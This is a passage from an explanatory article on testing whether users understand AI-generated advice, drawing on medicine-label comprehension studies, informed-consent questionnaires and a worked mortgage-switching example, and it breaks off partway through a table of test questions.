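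The index does not show whether the influence was good. Campagner and colleagues assess that with a measure of appropriate reliance that also uses people's confidence. When a user and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the user becomes more confident. When both are wrong, it counts if the user becomes less confident. Across the four studies, appropriate reliance was 0.51, slightly below what the researchers would expect by chance. But a specialist who is right and already fully confident can't become more confident, and the measure treats this as a failure. That may partly explain why the radiologists, who were 79% accurate unaided, got the worst result.

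### Advice with no known right answer

All of these measures of appropriateness require someone to know which answer was right. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers developed them mostly for classification tasks, where the answer is fixed, and that the output of generative AI often has no fixed answer. When a real borrower decides, nobody knows whether switching will save them money, because that depends on whether they sell within 24 months. Much personal advice can't be checked even later. Someone who takes a promotion and sees less of their children still won't know after four years which choice was correct.

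In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied dilemmas like this one with 121 people in the US and UK. They used a questionnaire about values to estimate which option each participant's values favoured, then showed replies from three AI advisers. One recommended the favoured option for reasons that matched the participant's values, another recommended it for different reasons, and a third used matching reasons to argue for the opposite option. Asked which adviser they would rather consult, participants picked the one that argued for the opposite option 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

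If the researchers had treated the favoured option as the right answer, the most popular adviser would have counted as always wrong. Perhaps participants wanted a challenge from someone who shared their values, or perhaps the questionnaire was a poor guide to what they would choose. Either way, the favoured option would be a weak standard for judging whether people relied on advice appropriately.

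An alternative is to test how stable the recommendation is. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) ask a model to choose between two options. They repeat the question, then reword it or reorder the options, then add realistic details, and finally move to broader or related situations. A recommendation that changes when they only repeat or reword the question gets "no warrant". One that changes only after they add details gets "conditional warrant". The advice to switch mortgages would probably get conditional warrant, since it should reverse if the question adds that the borrower will sell within a year.

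The ratings tended to be higher for recommendations that independent people agreed on, which is some evidence that the ratings measure something useful. But a model can be consistently wrong, and the method tests the recommendation without involving the user. A borrower could follow advice that is correctly rated as conditionally warranted without knowing the condition.

### Being right for no reason

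Even when researchers know the right answer, people can make good decisions without understanding the advice. A participant who read nothing and tossed a coin at every disagreement would, on average, score 0.5 for both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. This self-reliance score is higher than the 0.40 in the mortgage example.

Over many cases, researchers can detect a participant who decides by coin toss, because that participant follows right and wrong advice equally often. But a borrower usually chooses one mortgage, and a single decision can't reveal a pattern. Even a participant who usually follows right advice and rejects wrong advice may not understand it. If an AI happened to write longer answers when it was wrong, users could do this by learning to distrust long answers, without understanding any of the arguments.

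Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, warns that good short-term performance can hide that users are copying an AI's output without understanding its uncertainty or how it fails. Lee proposes calculating many measures from logs of first decisions, advice and final decisions, but lists comprehension of explanations separately, as part of what users should learn.

Recording what people used to reach a decision gives a somewhat better indication of their reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separately measured whether participants followed an AI's advice, used its explanation and used the underlying evidence. Participants who reported relying more on the AI tended to follow its advice more (a correlation of 0.43) and use its explanations somewhat more (0.26), but those who used the evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. Two people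 who give the same answer may therefore have reached it in different ways.

Suppose an AI adviser recommends the new mortgage to a borrower who will sell in ten months. Two participants had already decided against it, and both keep their decision after seeing the advice. One has worked out that the saving takes 24 months to cover the exit charge. The other thinks any offer with a 14-day deadline must be a scam. Both decisions count as correct self-reliance, but only the first participant would accept the same deal for a borrower who plans to stay. The researchers would have to ask both participants for their reasons to find this out.

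## Deciding what a user should be able to say about a recommendation

When a test asks people for their reasons, someone has to mark the answers. The first step in building the test is therefore to write an answer key, which lists the points a user should be able to state about a recommendation. The list is fixed before testing because a marker who writes it after reading the answers may be tempted to accept whatever most people said.

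### Choosing the points

The FDA has a method for choosing what to test on medicine labels, and most of it also applies to advice. US law requires labels to use terms that ordinary people are likely to read and understand. The FDA's nonbinding 2010 guidance on label comprehension studies explains how manufacturers can test this, for instance before a new drug goes on sale without a prescription or when they add a warning.

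Before the study, the manufacturer names its communication objectives, which are the ideas that consumers need to understand. Primary objectives are the messages with the greatest clinical consequence, which can include the dose or when to stop using the drug. Each has its own target level of comprehension. Secondary objectives, such as a reminder to keep eating a healthy diet, are less critical and need no target. The manufacturer can leave the rest of the label untested.

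For advice, the equivalent of clinical consequence is the harm a misunderstanding would do to the user. A borrower who doesn't realise that selling early wipes out the gain from switching mortgages could lose up to £3,600, while one who knows the monthly saving but thinks the new rate is 4.5% instead of 4.4% loses nothing. Lapse conditions will often be primary for the same reason that "when to stop" is on the FDA's list, because the harm comes later, when the user may no longer be consulting the adviser.

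The FCA's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty*, UK rules on whether customers understand what financial firms tell them, takes a similar approach to deciding which communications need testing. Firms should consider how important the customer's decision is and how much harm could follow if customers misunderstood or overlooked the information. The rules also warn against giving so much detail that customers can't decide well. This is a good reason to keep an answer key short, because developers who have to meet a 30-point key will probably build an adviser that makes all 30 points.

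### Gist and exact detail

The key also has to specify how exact an answer must be. According to the psychologist Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory, people store both the exact words or numbers (the verbatim form) and the meaning they take from them (the gist). Adults tend to decide using the gist, even when they can see the exact figures, and they remember it for longer.

*Effective Ways to Communicate Risk and Benefit* (Wilhelms and Reyna, 2013) describes an operation with a 2% chance of life-threatening complications. One patient later recalls the risk as 0% and another as 10%. The first patient's answer is closer, but that patient has missed that the operation is risky at all, so Wilhelms and Reyna argue that he or she can't give truly informed consent.

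A patient who says the risk is 10% when it is 2% could refuse an operation that would have been worth having, so knowing that there is "some risk" may not be enough. The answer key should require the gist that the decision depends on, which here might be that serious complications are possible but unlikely. That gist can differ from person to person, and panels of experienced clinicians and patients have sometimes worked it out together.

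Smith, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Improving women's knowledge about prenatal screening*, wrote a fixed marking key based on Reyna's theory to test a booklet about screening for Down syndrome. The key had 16 marks for concepts, such as that screening shows how likely a woman is to have a baby with the condition, and 6 for numbers, such as how accurate each test is. The researchers decided in advance that 17 of the 22 marks would count as adequate knowledge. Among the 29 women in the study, 4% reached that level before reading the booklet and 69% did afterwards.

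A total like this can hide which points people missed. A woman who got every number right could lose five concept marks and still pass, even if one of them was for knowing that screening gives only a chance. The FDA recommends setting a separate target for each primary point, which avoids this problem.

Exact detail matters when a small error could lead the user to do the wrong thing. A parent who remembers that a child needs "a small spoonful" of medicine has the gist but may give the wrong dose. A test can require exact detail without relying on memory. Participants in the FDA's label studies may look at the label while they answer, and users who can reopen their conversation with an AI adviser could consult it in the same way.

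For numbers in between, the cost of an error can determine how much error to allow. In the mortgage example, the borrower breaks even after 24 months, and selling a month earlier or later changes the result by £150. A borrower who thinks the figure is 21 months could lose £450 by switching and then selling after 21 months. One who thinks it is 27 months could refuse the deal and miss a gain of up to £450. If a £450 mistake is tolerable, the marker can accept any answer from 21 to 27 months, including "about two years".

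Some exact figures don't belong in the answer key. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026) describes a study in which seven people used a chatbot that recommends laptops and can show the scores behind its ranking. The chatbot gave each laptop a penalty for every feature that fell short of what the user wanted. One participant could not tell why a price penalty was 34%, and a test that asked users to repeat that number would not have shown whether they understood the ranking. The same participant was confused that a laptop had dropped in the ranking because of its storage, which they had never mentioned. The chatbot's assumption about storage would be worth including in the key, because a user who knows about it can correct it.

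### Advice that differs from user to user

An AI adviser, unlike a medicine label, may write something new for each user. Researchers who study what patients remember from medical consultations have a similar problem. *Measuring recall of medical information in non-English-speaking people with cancer* (Lipson-Smith, Hyatt and colleagues, 2017) describes how earlier researchers handled it. They used a standard questionnaire when consultations were nearly identical, adapted a template for each patient when consultations differed slightly, and usually interviewed patients when consultations varied widely.

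Lipson-Smith and colleagues recorded and transcribed each consultation, then split the medical content into units that each expressed a single idea. The number of units varied widely, from 10 to 189 per consultation. Two weeks after the consultation, interviewers phoned the patients and asked what they remembered. Each patient's score was the percentage of units they recalled. The researchers coded each consultation without knowing what the patient had said in the interview, so the answers could not influence the list of units.

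Their method doesn't require anyone to judge which units matter, so it gives every unit the same weight. A patient who forgot when to go to hospital would be marked down no more than one who forgot the name of a scan. The method also takes a lot of work for each conversation.

Developers of an AI adviser have three main options:

- A fixed key suits advice that makes much the same points to everyone. Experts can spend a long time on it, and every user's score is comparable. But it may ask about an exit charge that a particular borrower doesn't face, or leave out the parental leave that the borrower mentioned in the conversation.
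- Experts can write a key for each recommendation. This captures the details of the case but is slow and expensive, and experts may disagree about what matters.
- A second model can draft each key for people to check. This is fast enough for advice that varies a lot, but the checkers may not notice what the draft leaves out.

Most evidence about drafts written by models comes from rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. A rubric is much like an answer key, but the evidence is indirect because rubrics are usually used to grade a model's answers rather than a user's. In one *RubricBench* (2026) test, two people used rubrics to choose the better of two AI responses in 100 cases. They chose correctly 92% of the time with rubrics written by humans and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

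*RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two defects in generated rubrics. Some leave out an essential criterion, so a factual error goes unchecked, and others are so vague that a wrong answer passes. In the mortgage example, a draft key might omit the new lock-in. It might also include the criterion "understands that switching has a cost". A borrower who wrongly thinks the exit charge is £36 would meet that criterion.

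The omissions may follow a pattern. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that models' criteria favour surface features such as format and length, and neglect unstated requirements such as safety and whether a task is feasible. Extra computing power does not correct this. Criteria also differ considerably between models. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models missed the fine-grained clinical criteria in rubrics written by people, though it measured this partly by comparing wording, which penalises good criteria that are worded differently.

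Models don't always write worse rubrics than people do. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which concerns long answers to research questions, rubrics from an automated method won significantly more comparisons than rubrics written by humans. They also beat rubrics a model wrote using only what it learned in training. This suggests that how a rubric is drafted matters as much as whether a person or a model drafts it.

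In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game with AI help, then tested how well each student understood their own code. They found a sensible way to divide the work of writing the questions. For questions about what the code did, the researchers wrote 12 templates, a professional engineer reviewed them, and GPT-5.2 filled them in using the student's code. For questions about what the code contained, the researchers took the right answers directly from the code and had the model write only the wrong options.

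One of the researchers checked the completed templates on ten sample programs, five of them faulty. Two students tried 12 of the recall questions without seeing the code and got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording did not give the answers away. Students whose AI agent edited the code for them did better on the initial task, but the finished test showed that they understood the code much less well than students who had to write or adapt it themselves.

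The developers of a mortgage adviser could divide the work similarly. People would write the template "selling within __ months loses money", and ordinary software would calculate the number of months, in this case 24. A model could then search the conversation for anything unusual, such as parental leave, and suggest extra points. A person would check every primary point before the test.

### Checking what the adviser said

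The answer key should come from the facts of the case, such as the lender's offer and what the user told the adviser. If it comes from the adviser's reply, it can contain only what the adviser mentioned, so a borrower who never heard about the new lock-in could still get full marks. But a key based on the facts may include points the adviser never gave the user a chance to learn.

Before scoring the user, someone does a disclosure check, which records whether the adviser stated each point, so that the adviser's omissions don't count as the user's failures.

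In a trial at a Swiss emergency department, Siegrist, Mata and colleagues (2021, *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*) trained some doctors to organise what they told patients who were going home, and others to show empathy. The researchers then asked 196 patients what they remembered. The doctors trained in empathy had not mentioned warning signs to 32 of their 111 patients, compared with 1 of 85 for the doctors trained in structure.

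Siegrist and colleagues scored patients only on what their doctor had mentioned. By that measure, patients of empathy-trained doctors remembered 29% of the warning signs and the other patients remembered 28%. If the researchers had given a zero to every patient who heard nothing about warning signs, the figures would have been about 21% and 28%. The patients of the empathy-trained doctors would have seemed to have worse memories because of what their doctors left out.

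The researchers could see these omissions because they had listed warning signs as a category before the trial. They did not try to judge which individual statements mattered most, reasoning that experts cannot easily define this. Anyone writing an answer key for advice has to make that judgement, but having two experts rank the points separately would at least show where they disagree.

Scoring borrowers only on what the adviser mentioned can also hide what it left out, unless developers report the omissions. Suppose an adviser mentions the new lock-in to 60 of 100 borrowers, and 45 of them can state it. Of the 40 it didn't tell, 6 know about the lock-in from the lender's paperwork. Overall, 51% of borrowers know about it, but the score is 75% because it counts only those the adviser told. If the adviser told only borrowers who asked, fewer would hear about the lock-in, but the score would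 probably rise because people who ask are likely to be paying attention. Developers should therefore publish the disclosure rate, here 60%, beside the comprehension rate.

Users can also help identify what a recommendation leaves out. *The Influence of Online Health Information Seeking Before a Consultation* describes a test that asked cancer patients about statements taken from transcripts of their own consultations. The answer "this information was not discussed" scored zero because the surgeon or nurse had discussed it. If a test instead drew its questions from the facts of the case, that answer would sometimes be right. A borrower who says "it never told me about that" may have read the advice carefully and noticed an omission.

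The check needs a third category for points the adviser got wrong. If the adviser wrongly says the borrower can change deals at any time for free, and the borrower repeats this, the borrower has understood the adviser but is misinformed. Marking the point as "stated wrongly" attributes the mistake to the adviser.

A model could do most of the checking when there are thousands of conversations. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini judged whether responses met criteria written by experts, and its judgements across eight runs agreed with each other on 97.2% of the criteria. A model can be consistently wrong, so people would still need to check a sample.

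### A key for the mortgage

This key covers the recommendation to switch from 5.4% to 4.4%:

| Rank | Point | Acceptable paraphrase | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Payments fall by £150 a month | "About £1,800 a year less" | "My payments go down by 1%" |
| Primary | Leaving the old deal costs £3,600 | "Three and a half grand to get out" | "The new lender covers the fee" |
| Primary | Moving to another deal within four years means another charge | "I'm tied in again for four years" | "I can switch again for free if rates drop" |
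| Primary | Selling within 24 months leaves the borrower worse off than not switching | "Only worth it if we stay about two years" | "I'm better off from the first month" |
| Primary | The adviser did not know whether the borrower plans to sell | "It never asked if we might move" | "It can't know everything" |
| Primary | The offer expires after 14 days | The correct date | "There's no rush" |
| Secondary | The net gain over four years is £3,600 | "About three and a half thousand after the fee" | "I'll be £7,200 better off" |
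| Secondary | Neither lender charges a borrower who repays the loan because of a sale | "Selling doesn't trigger a fee" | "I'd pay a penalty if I sold" |
| Secondary | The borrower will still owe £180,000 | "It doesn't touch the loan itself" | "The lower rate pays the loan off faster" |

The questions don't test the exact interest rates or the lender's name. The wrong answers are guesses at what borrowers would say, and a small pilot would show which ones they give. "My payments go down by 1%" is an easy mistake because the rate falls by one percentage point, but the monthly payment falls from £810 to £660, or by about 19%.

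Only the expiry date has to be exact, because a borrower who applies a day late loses the offer. The answer "It can't know everything" fails because it is true of any adviser and wouldn't prompt the borrower to think about a sale.

The £180,000 debt is secondary, even though it is by far the largest sum in the table, because the borrower will owe the same amount with either deal. A borrower who thinks the debt is shrinking has a serious problem that the lender should want to know about, but the misunderstanding doesn't affect whether to switch. The debt would be primary in a test of whether borrowers understand the mortgage itself, rather than the advice to switch.

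Suppose the adviser wrote: "Switching saves you £150 a month. You'd pay £3,600 to leave your current deal, so you'd be ahead after two years. The offer is open for 14 days." The adviser has stated the saving, the exit charge and the deadline. A borrower could work out from the two-year figure that selling sooner would lose money, so it is reasonable to count that point as stated too. The adviser left out the new lock-in and did not say that it knew nothing about the borrower's plans. A borrower who can't name the lock-in should lose no marks, but the omission should count against the adviser.

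## Asking users to state the benefits and downsides

Once testers have an answer key, they need questions to check whether users know the points in it. The way a question is asked can greatly affect the result. For example, a borrower might recognise an exit charge in a list of options but not think of it when asked what switching would cost.

*A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials* reports a pilot study in which 35 adults in southern Africa answered questions about a hypothetical vaccine trial. The study covered the same four ideas with closed questions, which had a set of answers to choose from, and open questions, which people answered in their own words. Average scores for each idea ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 on the closed questions, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 on the open ones.

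The question format changed which idea seemed hardest. The risk of a false positive test had the highest score on the closed questions and the lowest on the open ones, while the reverse was true for the need for contraception. Researchers who used only closed questions would have rewritten the explanation of contraception, and those who used only open questions would have rewritten the one about false positives. Open questions can also underestimate what people know, because people may leave out points that seem too obvious to mention.

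### Six forms of question

| Form | Example | What it can show | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "How well do you understand the costs, from 1 to 5?" | How clear the advice felt | A few seconds, with nothing to mark | People can feel sure and be wrong |
| True or false | "Leaving the old deal is free. True or false?" | Whether users can tell a true statement from a false one | Software can mark it | Half of blind guesses are right |
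| Multiple choice | "Leaving the old deal costs: nothing, £360, £3,600, I don't know" | Whether users recognise the answer, and which mistakes they make | Software can mark it, but believable wrong options take work to write | The options give clues |
| Free recall | "What would switching cost?" | What comes to mind without clues | Someone has to mark the answers | Users may know more than they write |
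| Teach-back | "Explain this advice to me in your own words" | How users connect the points, including mistakes nobody predicted | A conversation with each user, plus marking | Articulate people may seem to understand more |
| Scenario | "Priya switches, then finds a cheaper deal. What happens if she moves to it?" | Whether users can apply a point to a case | Careful writing, plus marking of reasons | A mistake may come from misreading the story or from arithmetic |

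Teach-back involves correcting people's mistakes as well as finding them, so only the user's first explanation measures what the adviser got across.

Apart from guessing, another weakness of true-or-false questions is that some people agree with almost any statement. Minnies, Hawkridge and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial*, questioned 192 South African mothers who had just agreed to let researchers take blood from their babies for a tuberculosis study. Of these, 73% agreed that they had enrolled "even though my baby will receive no extra treatment", and 45% agreed that they had enrolled because their child might get better treatment. These figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the mothers agreed with both statements. Perhaps some hoped for better care in general and didn't think of it as extra treatment, but others may just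 have tended to agree. A test with equal numbers of true and false statements would give someone who agrees with everything only half marks.

Scenario questions can reveal problems that factual questions miss. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* describes a test with 11 factual questions and one that required an inference. Participants answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly, but only about 35% got the inference right. The results were nearly the same whether people learned about the research from a video or on paper. A single question is weak evidence, because it may just have been confusing, but a purely factual test would have given no hint of a problem.

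### Wording the questions

The FDA's guidance on medicine labels has rules for wording questions, and most of them apply equally well to advice. It recommends limiting multiple choice because answers that people produce themselves are more reliable evidence of comprehension. Multiple-choice questions should include "I don't know" as an option so that people don't have to guess.

A question with two possible answers needs a follow-up that asks for the reason. In the guidance's example, John has diabetes and would like to take a drug. The interviewer asks whether that is okay, then asks, "Why did you say that?" In the mortgage example, a borrower might correctly say that leaving the old deal isn't free and explain that "banks charge for everything", but may not know about the £3,600.

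People who don't know the answer to a multiple-choice question may choose an option like "talk to a doctor" because it sounds prudent. When that option is also the correct answer, the FDA recommends not using multiple choice. "Check with a mortgage broker first" would cause the same problem in a question about financial advice.

Questions can also give away the answer. The guidance's example of a leading question describes how Joe developed a rash, stopped taking the drug and saw his doctor, then asks whether this was okay. A better version mentions only the rash and asks what Joe should do. An earlier question can also give away the answer to a later one. If the third question mentions the exit charge, the fourth can't test whether borrowers know that there is one.

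The FDA also advises against asking what people intend to do. "Would you switch?" is a poor comprehension question because borrowers who understand the deal equally well may give different answers.

Testers also have to decide whether to use an interviewer. *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences* points out that questionnaires people complete themselves are cheaper and quicker. But people who read poorly may understand the advice and still get a written question wrong. An interviewer can read the questions aloud, although a badly trained one may steer people towards the right answers.

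### Correcting for lucky guesses

Suppose a borrower answers ten questions with four options each. The borrower knows six of the answers and guesses blindly at the other four. On average, one of those four guesses will be right, so the borrower gets seven right and three wrong. The usual correction works backwards from the wrong answers to estimate how many of the right ones were luck:

corrected score = *R* − *W* ÷ (*k* − 1) = 7 − 3 ÷ 3 = 6

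Here *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong answers and *k* the number of options. Blind guessing produces, on average, *k* − 1 wrong answers for every right one, so dividing *W* by *k* − 1 gives the expected number of lucky guesses. "I don't know" isn't one of the *k* options and counts as neither right nor wrong. With true-or-false questions, *k* is 2, so a user with seven right answers and three wrong ones scores 7 − 3 = 4.

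The correction works better for groups than for individuals. The borrower who knows six answers has a 32% chance of guessing wrong on all of the other four, which would give a corrected score of 6 − 4 ÷ 3 = 4.7.

The correction for guessing also assumes that people who get a question wrong are guessing, when they may firmly believe something false. Minnies and colleagues asked the mothers how they and their babies would benefit from the study. The correct answer was that there were no immediate benefits, and 70 of the 191 who answered (37%) chose it. Another 98 thought the study would protect their baby against tuberculosis, and 23 expected better treatment at clinics. The question had three options, so the corrected score is 70 − 121 ÷ 2 = 9.5, which implies that only 5% of the mothers knew the answer.

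If all the mothers had been guessing, they would have chosen the two wrong answers about equally often, but they didn't. If all 23 who expected better treatment were guessing, then about 23 of the mothers who chose each of the other answers were probably guessing too. That leaves 47 mothers, or 25%, who knew there were no immediate benefits, and 75 who really believed the study would protect their baby. The share who understood could therefore be 37%, 25% or 5%, depending on what the tester assumes about the wrong answers. Publishing how many people chose each option lets readers judge those assumptions for themselves.

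### Questionnaires from medical research

Medical researchers have long tested whether people understand the studies they agree to join. Cohen, Byrom and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*, describe five established instruments:

| Instrument | Format |
|---|---|
| QuIC (Quality of Informed Consent) | 20 statements to mark "agree", "disagree" or "unsure", and 14 self-ratings from 1 to 5 |
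| BICEP (Brief Informed Consent Evaluation Protocol) | 12 open questions, which the interviewer scores |
| DICCQ (Digitised Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire) | 9 yes-or-no questions, 10 multiple-choice questions and 7 that people answer aloud from memory |
| UBACC (University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent) | 10 open questions on matters such as the study's purpose, risks and benefits |
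| MacCAT-CR (MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research) | Separate scores for understanding (0 to 26), appreciation (0 to 6) and reasoning (0 to 8), and a check that the person can express a choice |

UBACC and MacCAT-CR assess whether someone is capable of giving consent, which is a different matter from whether a particular explanation worked.

Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026) reviewed 148 studies in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* and found that researchers used QuIC more than any other tool. It takes about seven minutes, which may explain its popularity, but it isn't the instrument with the best evidence behind it. The reviewers' table rates the evidence for its quality as low, although their discussion calls it moderate. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, put studies that used QuIC in their highest category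 for validity because it is an established instrument.

Faisal and colleagues gave only three tools a high rating, and two of those don't involve questioning participants. With P-QIC (Process and Quality of Informed Consent), an observer scores how well someone conducts a consent discussion. Its developers tested it on videos of actors. With PIC (Participatory and Informed Consent), a researcher reviews a recording or transcript and separately scores how well the recruiter explained each point and how well the participant seemed to understand it, which takes about 56 minutes.

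PIC is an appealing model for evaluating AI advisers because their conversations already exist as transcripts, and its two scores resemble a disclosure check and a comprehension test. Its weakness is that researchers can't score the understanding of a user who reads the advice and types only "thanks".

The third highly rated tool, DICCQ, does question participants. An interviewer reads the questions aloud in the participant's own language, which takes about 22 minutes. Its developers validated it mainly among people with low literacy in The Gambia, so the high rating may not apply to other groups. None of these instruments would work unchanged for an AI adviser, since a borrower doesn't need to know about placebos, but DICCQ's mix of formats is worth copying.

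### Self-ratings compared with tests

Fourteen of QuIC's 34 items are self-ratings, and many studies of AI explanations also rely on self-ratings. Several experiments have compared these ratings with test results.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed people an AI's predictions of whether borrowers would default. Coloured shading showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk. After studying these explanations, 107 online participants rated their understanding of the AI at an average of 4.75 out of 7. They then answered eight questions about what it would predict in other cases and got an average of 2.66 right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

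Their average rating was still 4.63 after they answered the questions, and fell to 3.64 only when they saw their results. Taking a test may therefore do little to correct people's confidence unless they learn how they did.

More recent work has found that an explanation can raise ratings without improving understanding. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, then a second version with one of three kinds of explanation. The managers rated each version on qualities such as comprehensibility, trustworthiness and usefulness, and answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about it.

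All three explanations raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But a list of the AI's ranking criteria lowered test scores at every level of self-reported AI literacy. Among managers with medium AI literacy, for example, the average fell from 2.68 to 2.20 out of 5. Explanations of what would have changed an applicant's rank lowered scores in the group with the lowest AI literacy and made no clear difference to scores in the other groups.

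The only group that improved was managers with high AI literacy who saw which features mattered for each applicant. Their score rose from 1.98 to 3.35, but it started unusually low, so some of the gain may be regression to the mean. All participants also saw the plain dashboard first, which makes it harder to separate the effect of an explanation from that of practice or fatigue.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested explanations with no useful content. They asked 189 people in the US to choose the best age for fictional people to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each practice case, one group received real explanations, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group received empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run.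 A third group received no explanations.

In the test that followed, people who had seen real explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had seen none. But people given real explanations and people given empty ones were equally satisfied with the AI.

Self-rated understanding differs somewhat from satisfaction, however. Shymanski and colleagues also asked people whether the explanations had helped them understand, and those who said yes tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). This could mean that people can partly tell when an explanation has helped, or that people who find a task easy partly credit the explanation.

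A study of medical consent found a similarly modest link between how well people thought they understood and how well they scored. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, gave 275 Romanian adults a description of a medical procedure and eight multiple-choice questions. Participants scored an average of 6.81 out of 8 and rated their understanding at 4.22 out of 5, so as a group they weren't obviously overconfident. But the correlation between rating and score was only 0.35, so the rating is a poor guide to which individuals understood. Most people did well, and the small variation in scores may have weakened the correlation. The share of correct answers ranged from 95% on the easiest question to 65% on the hardest, and a single overall rating can't show which points people missed.

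People can also rate their own understanding too low. Cohen and colleagues describe a 501-person trial in which people who used electronic consent materials understood as much as those who used paper but felt less confident in their understanding. A developer who relied on ratings would have wrongly concluded that people understood less with the electronic version.

*Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures* compared all three approaches in a mock HIV prevention trial in Tanzania. Women's ratings of how easy the information was to understand were high relative to their scores on both closed and open questions. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that users understand a recommendation. But ratings are easy enough to collect from every user, and a sudden drop might show developers where to look for a problem.

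### Which points people miss

People often understand risks less well than benefits, though not always. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled many studies and estimated that 74% of participants understood the potential benefits of a trial and 67% understood the potential risks. The margins of error overlap, so this gap could be due to chance. Only 55% could name at least one risk. We would expect a lower figure when people have to produce an answer themselves, but naming risks is also closer to what borrowers need to do, since nobody gives them a list of possible downsides when they are deciding.

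*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) also found that patients had particular difficulty with risks and side effects, as well as with placebos and random assignment. But the South African mothers had more trouble with benefits. While 79% picked out the most common risk of the blood test, only 37% knew there were no immediate benefits. Most of the others believed in a benefit that didn't exist. A test of benefits should therefore check whether people believe in imaginary ones as well as whether they know the real ones.

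### Testing size and balance

A borrower may know that switching has a benefit or a cost but be badly wrong about its size. Testers can catch this mistake by asking first about direction ("Would the monthly payment go up, go down or stay the same?") and then about size ("By about how much?"). They mark the two answers separately, with whatever margin of error the answer key allows.

Some borrowers will know both amounts but have trouble comparing them, because £150 is a monthly saving and £3,600 is a single payment. A third question can ask whether the borrower will have saved more or less in the first year after switching than it cost to leave the old deal. The right answer is less, because a year's savings come to £1,800.

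A single total can also hide a one-sided view. Suppose a test covers one benefit and one downside. If 50 of 100 borrowers know only the benefit and the other 50 know only the downside, the average score is 50%. The average would also be 50% if half knew both points and half knew neither. Scoring benefits and downsides separately doesn't help, since both scores are 50% in either case.

The share of borrowers who can state both a benefit and a downside does separate the two cases, because it is zero in the first and 50% in the second. For a longer key, testers can report four figures:

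- the share of benefits that users stated
- the share of downsides that users stated
- the share of users who stated at least one of each
- the share of users who stated a benefit that doesn't exist

Questions about benefits and downsides also need to have the same format. In the southern African pilot, people scored 0.84 on false positives when they could choose from a list and 0.4 when they couldn't. If a test used multiple choice for benefits and open questions for downsides, users could seem to have ignored the downsides even if they knew both equally well.

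### A test of mortgage forms

Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) used several of these methods in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, a Federal Trade Commission staff report, to test whether borrowers could understand the cost disclosures that mortgage lenders had to provide. They recruited 819 recent mortgage borrowers in 12 places. Half received the existing forms for two made-up loans, and half received a new three-page form that the researchers had designed.

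Participants answered questions while looking at the forms. Some questions tested direction by asking which of the two loans was higher or lower on a particular cost. Others tested size by asking for an amount, and others asked whether a loan had a certain feature, such as a penalty for paying it off early.

People with the existing forms answered 61% of the questions correctly, and people with the new form answered 80% correctly. The improvement was larger for complicated loans (from 56% to 78%) than for simple ones (from 66% to 82%). With the existing forms, borrowers who had used mainstream lenders did only slightly better than those who had used subprime lenders, which serve people with weaker credit.

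The results for individual questions are more useful than the averages:

| What people had to identify | Wrong with existing forms | Wrong with new form |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two loans was cheaper | 37% | 24% |
| The amount of the loan | 51% | 13% |
| A penalty for refinancing in two years | 68% | 44% |
| The amount of that penalty | 95% | 42% |
| A large final payment | 30% | 30% |

The new form was much better overall but no better at alerting people to the large final payment, although the designers had highlighted it. Someone who looked only at the average would not have known that this part needed more work.

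The 95% figure does not really show a failure of comprehension, because the existing forms did not state the amount of the penalty. Lacko and Pappalardo were comparing whole forms, so it was fair to count a missing fact against the old ones. But some of the 19-point improvement probably came from including more information rather than explaining it better. A disclosure check would separate the two effects.

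Because the test asked people to look for information, it doesn't show what they would have noticed while buying a house. To study that, the researchers also interviewed 36 recent borrowers and compared what they believed about their loans with their loan documents. Most began the interview pleased with their mortgage, but many had loans that cost considerably more than they thought or had restrictions they didn't know about. Some seemed to learn of these only during the interview.

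### Questions for the invented mortgage

These questions test whether borrowers understand the benefits and downsides of switching from a 5.4% interest rate to 4.4%. Borrowers can reopen the adviser's reply while they answer, but they can't change earlier answers.

| Order | Question | Good answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "How well do you understand this advice, from 1 to 5?" | None (recorded but not marked) | Confidence before the test |
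| 2 | "A friend has the same mortgage and has received the same advice. What would you tell them about it?" | Any points from the key | Whether a downside comes to mind without a prompt |
| 3 | "What would your friend gain by switching?" | Lower monthly payments | The benefit |
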